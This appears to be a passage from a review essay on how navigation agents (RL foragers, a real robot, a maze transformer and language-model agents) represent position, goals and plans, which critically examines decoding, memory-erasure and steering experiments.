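The blind agents received their position in the episode frame at every step, so that was the easiest frame for them to store places in. Their results leave open which frame an agent would use if it weren't given one, how far ahead its memory reaches, and whether its actions depend on the information a decoder can extract. Later studies examined these questions in foraging agents, a fast robot, transformers and language models. In several of these experiments, however, training taught the network to track positions, which makes the results harder to interpret.

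*Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early case. The researchers first trained a recurrent network to track its position from its speed and rate of turning. It learned from labelled examples to predict the activity of simulated place cells, which respond at particular places, and head-direction cells, which respond to particular headings. Some of its units became active at regularly spaced points across the arena, much like the grid cells in mammals' brains. A navigation agent then received this network's output. Whenever the agent reached the goal, the system stored the network's code for that location and fed it to the policy afterwards. When the researchers swapped in the code for a different place, the agent went there, which shows that the policy used the code. Only the grid-like pattern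 emerged without being specified, since the researchers had trained the network to track position and had built the store for the goal.

### The frame that training supplies

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, tested for egocentric and allocentric positions separately. Their agents forage in a simulated arena of 96 × 96 cells with food, water and predators. An agent sees only the 9 × 11 cells around it, and earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. It has no assigned goal location, so it must choose where to go. As an auxiliary task, the main agents also reported their displacement from the starting point at every step.

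The researchers trained linear decoders on the first 75% of each run and tested them on the rest. An allocentric decoder estimated positions relative to the start of the run, and an egocentric decoder estimated them relative to the agent's body. They compared the errors with a chance level based on the agent's average displacement. The allocentric decoder did better than chance for positions up to 50–100 steps in the past or future, but the egocentric decoder's errors stayed at chance.

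When the researchers removed the position-reporting task and trained agents with reward alone, a linear decoder could not extract either kind of position from the memory better than chance. The allocentric result therefore reflects the frame that the researchers trained in, and is not evidence that agents tend to form an allocentric map without that training.

The egocentric result is also only weak evidence that the agent lacked body-centred information. Converting a position from the episode frame to the egocentric frame takes a subtraction and a rotation. A linear decoder can do the subtraction, but it cannot rotate by a varying heading, because that requires multiplying one stored quantity by another. The decoder could therefore have failed even if the memory contained everything needed to compute egocentric positions.

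Learning to report position seemed to help the agents. Those trained without the task did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. But an extra task can change the other things a network learns, so this doesn't show that the policy uses the position when it picks an action. The agents' behaviour is better evidence that they remember places in some form. Across 7,978 choices of which food patch to revisit, they favoured patches where they had been recently and had seen more food, and avoided those where they had met predators. An agent without a recurrent memory often got stuck in small loops.

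In a study of a physical robot, training supplied the egocentric frame instead. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, trained a PointNav agent that receives its goal once, as a distance and direction from the starting pose. The agent also receives colour images, a ring of distance readings and two estimates of its own pose, one from the wheels and one from a laser scanner. The goal and both pose estimates are in the episode frame, so the agent has to work out the goal's egocentric position itself. To help, the researchers trained a linear output to predict that position from the agent's memory, using the true positions from the simulator.

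The egocentric goal is easy to extract from this agent's memory because training required it to be. Neither study shows which frame a network would develop from reward alone, and I don't think their opposite results count as a disagreement about how agents represent space.

### A few seconds ahead

Janny and colleagues trained their agent for 500 million steps in simulated buildings, with a model of how the real robot accelerates and brakes. The agent chooses one of 28 combinations of forward and turning speed three times a second. It attempted 20 routes in a real building four times each and succeeded in 92.5% of runs. An otherwise similar agent trained without the motion model succeeded in 10%. The study includes 262 real runs in total.

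To test whether the memory contains information about the robot's future, the researchers trained decoders to predict the robot's pose at each of the next 20 steps (about 6 seconds) from the memory at a single moment. In buildings not used in training, a linear decoder's position predictions were off by 0.77 m on average. The robot could travel about 6 m in that time at the top speed used in training, 1 m/s. The researchers argue that such accuracy requires information about how the robot moves and some plan for what it will do next.

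The error fell to 0.44 m when the decoder also received the goal and the action taken just before the predicted moment. For any prediction more than one step ahead, that action lies in the future, so the decoder gets part of the plan from outside the memory. The 0.77 m result doesn't have this problem, but it lacks a simple baseline. The robot's current velocity is among the inputs, and a fast robot in a corridor usually keeps going. Comparison with a decoder that assumes constant velocity, or one trained on an untrained network's memory, would show how much of the accuracy depends on a plan.

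The researchers also looked for a learned motion model by changing the simulated robot's physics or adding noise to its odometry. To compare these changes, they measured how far each one shifted the robot's path over 5 seconds of identical commands. Odometry noise did the most harm, but slower responses and altered damping did almost as much. They compared the agent to a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the next state from a motion model and corrects it with sensor readings. The results fit that description, but an agent with fixed reactions tuned to one robot would also do badly on another.

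Janny and colleagues also decoded a map of free and blocked space in a 3 m square around the robot. In both simulated and real runs, the decoded maps matched the building well, even near doors and glass walls. The largest errors were in the area outside the view of the robot's depth sensors. If the memory held a good record of places the robot had just passed, the decoder should have been able to fill in some of that area. This suggests to me that much of the map comes from the latest distance readings, which already describe nearby walls.

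### What the value estimate shows

Evidence for longer plans comes from the agent's *value function*, an estimate of how much reward is still to come. The network learns to produce this estimate alongside its actions, and both come from the same memory. In one run, people were blocking a doorway on the robot's chosen route. The robot tried another way, and its value estimate fell below zero while it failed to get past some glass panels. The estimate jumped as soon as the robot turned back, although it still had a long way to go. The final estimate was 2.5, the reward for a success.

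The jump suggests that the network distinguishes a promising route from a dead end, rather than just measuring the distance left. But the evidence is a single run that the researchers interpreted afterwards, and the value estimate doesn't choose the robot's actions. The jump also doesn't show whether the network has computed the turns of the new route or has only learned that turning back usually helps.

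The researchers found no evidence of correct long-term plans. They describe "tunnel vision", in which the robot enters passages that a person could see were blocked. The robot failed every time on one route whose walking distance was much longer than its straight-line distance. Such routes should be hard for an agent given its goal as a displacement, because a displacement specifies only the straight-line distance and direction to the goal.

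The foraging agents spent about a quarter of their steps asleep and not moving, so their current position already gives a fair idea of where they will be 50 steps later. Predicting their position 50–100 steps ahead is therefore easier than the much longer horizon suggests, and the chance level may only partly correct for this.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, decoded the individual moves in an agent's plans. The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, which receives a text drawing of a whole grid with the walls, the goal and its own position marked. A decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves from the model's internal state either before or after it reasoned in writing. It predicted all ten at once, so it could not use its first guesses to fill in the rest.

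| Moves that must all be correct | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| First move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| First five moves | 7.3% | lower than before reasoning |

Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, so the model's state does contain some information about the path ahead. But a decoder that could extract only the rough direction of the goal would also beat random guessing, because paths across a grid often continue in one direction. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to decode and later moves harder.

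### Finding a direction without planning a route

Decoding a future path doesn't reveal how the agent chose it. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) tried to find out how an agent makes that choice. They trained a transformer, a network that can look up any earlier item in its input, to navigate mazes using only stored records of experience. Each record contains a place, an action, the place that action led to and any reward. Random numbers stand for the places and change from maze to maze. Given these records and then its current place, the network has to choose the best move. It learned from examples of correct moves in many other mazes.

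Here the network has to infer the goal from the stored step that led to a reward, rather than being given a displacement, a category or a photograph. In new 5 × 5 grids, one such step was usually enough for nearly the best possible performance. When the stored steps contained only a roundabout path to the reward, the network found a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves.

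Linear decoders tested on new grids could recover the current location to within about one cell, as well as the angle to the goal, by the second of the network's three layers. The internal states had no spatial order when only one step was stored, but with 250 stored steps they were arranged much like the grid, so the arrangement must come from the stored experience and not from the current input alone.

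Fang and Rajan then considered two standard explanations for the network's choices. One was that it follows *value gradients*, giving each place a value that rises towards the reward and moving to places with higher values. They could easily decode values in the grids, but the decoder was more accurate when they defined value by straight-line distance than by the available moves, so they concluded that the decoder was picking up geometry. In a second set of mazes, which branch like a tree, they could decode values only within two or three steps of the reward, so values could not guide the network from farther away.

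The network appears to choose its moves without looking up the places between its position and the goal. The researchers measured how much each stored step affected the decision. Steps near the current place and near the goal mattered, while those in between had little effect. When the researchers blocked the network from looking up the places in between, it still chose correctly. In the grids, blocking steps near the current place or the goal made its choices worse, mainly when they were blocked in the second layer. Their explanation is that this layer compares the two positions and finds the angle between them, and the network then moves in that direction.

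The tree mazes have no such shortcut. A full maze has 127 places, but a left or right turn is correct at only six of them, all on the route from the root to the goal. Everywhere else, the best move is back towards the root. A decoder could identify which stored steps lay on that route. In the last layer, the network needed to look up only steps that involved its current place, and it performed worse when the researchers restricted it to steps off the route. The network seems to tag the important steps as it reads them and check for a tag when it has to move.

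These tests are good evidence against a step-by-step search at the moment of decision, but I'm less convinced that they rule out planning altogether. The tags appear to spread outwards from the goal as the network links one stored step to the next, so some planning may happen before the network selects a move. Blocking a step shows that the network depends on it, but the researchers didn't alter the decoded angle to see whether the move would change.

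A direction to the goal is also a better guide in a small, regular grid than in a building, where walls often force a detour.

### Erasing or inserting memories

Janny and colleagues tested whether their robot needed its memory by resetting that memory to zero during real runs. At each reset, they restated the goal relative to the robot's current pose so that it still had the correct destination.

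| When the robot's memory was erased | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 40% |
| Once, within 2 m of the goal (standard setting) | 100% |
| Also every 30 seconds | 85% |
| Also every 10 seconds | 80% |
| Also every 3 seconds | 75% |

More frequent erasing lowered success, and the robot got stuck because it lost its record of which places it had tried. The 25-point drop may be overstated. The 100% success rate comes from 14 runs, while the other percentages are possible with 20 runs but not with 14. In the main experiment, which used 20 routes, the standard agent averaged 92.5%.

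The robot could still reach most goals with only 3 seconds of memory, whereas the blind agents benefited from memories hundreds of steps old. The robot has less to remember because it can see walls and receives a fresh goal vector after each reset. The result in the first row is more surprising, because the robot stopped too early when it kept its memory to the end. The researchers link this to the fixed goal, which the agent must keep converting from the episode frame. The robot also needed accurate localization for the last few metres. When the researchers replaced the laser-based position with one estimated from camera images, success fell from 100% to 42.9%.

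Erasing the whole memory shows that some part of it matters, but not whether the decoded map or path does. Li and Liu ran a more selective experiment in a maze where the agent has to find the goal by exploring. They inserted or randomised only the parts of memory most closely related to the shape of the path. To choose those parts, they looked for weighted sums of memory units that correlated with features of the path. The ten strongest pairs each had a correlation above 0.8 in the trained agent, compared with about 0.1 to 0.2 in random networks, although one of their figures shows the first few pairs correlating strongly in random networks too.

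According to the paper's introduction, disrupting these parts doubled path length and halved success, but the detailed results show only that the agent loses the benefit of the inserted memory. This shows that the inserted information speeds up the agent, but not that ordinary navigation depends on it.

### Language models that hold a map

Arghal and colleagues also decoded a map from GPT-OSS-20B before it reasoned. A small neural network predicted whether each cell was the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, and was right about 70% of the time. On 11 × 11 grids its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear decoder. The decoded maps showed the goal and the agent's position more clearly than the walls. The network found the goal cell in 83–99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it often marked neighbouring cells as the goal too. Even on 15 × 15 grids, its best guesses for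 the goal and the agent were less than two cells off on average.

The researchers then compared the agent's moves with the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of moves were the best available on that map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. The researchers suggest that many errors come from an imprecise internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. That is possible, but some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. The moves also matched the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, at about 87% averaged the same way.

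The model may not need the decoded map, because it can still access the full drawing in its input. To test whether the model uses the map, the researchers replaced parts of its internal state with the corresponding parts from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere. Replacing one layer at the positions they had decoded from did not change the model's moves. Moves changed only when they replaced all layers at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it outputs a move. Replacing every layer over the grid is close to giving the model a different grid, so the experiment doesn't establish that the decoded map guides its actions.

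*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer gap between what a model represents and how it acts. The study tested GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 5 × 5 grids. The model observes only the four cells next to it, but its prompt lists the goal's coordinates, its own position and every cell observed so far. In the two larger models, a linear decoder correctly labelled 96% and 98% of the cells as free, blocked or unknown, compared with about 61% for always guessing the most common label at each position. Because the map is already in the prompt, this mostly shows that the models encode it.

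The more interesting decoder estimated how many steps would remain after each possible move, given the known obstacles. It identified the best move even where the agent had to take a detour and counting rows and columns to the goal would give the wrong answer. The models often chose a worse move than the decoder did. The model was right and the decoder wrong in less than 2% of decisions.

| Model | Decisions where the decoder was right and the model wrong | Success without steering | Success with steering |
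|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 58.3% | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 58% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 34.2% | 59% | 68% |

"Not used" is a little too strong, since the models chose the best move in roughly 40% to 64% of decisions. The decoder also had the advantage of training on correct distances. In a grid this small, it might compute some of the answers itself by combining the goal's direction with nearby obstacles. Its success on detours makes that less likely to explain the whole result, but an untrained network would have been a useful control.

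The last column comes from an attempt to make the models act on this information. Shifting the internal state in the direction that the decoder reads had little effect on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues then measured how the state normally changes when one cell in the prompt switches from free to blocked, and learned how those changes relate to the estimated distances. Adding such a change made the models favour the better move more consistently, especially in later layers. Scrambled or random changes of the same size did not have as consistent an effect. So the direction that best allows a decoder to read a quantity may differ from the direction through which that quantity influences action.

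Steering during whole runs raised success for all three models, but the test used only 100 maps, and two of the gains were six and nine maps. The researchers also replaced any move into a known obstacle or off the grid with the highest-scoring legal move. This correction could account for part of the improvement unless the unsteered runs had it too.
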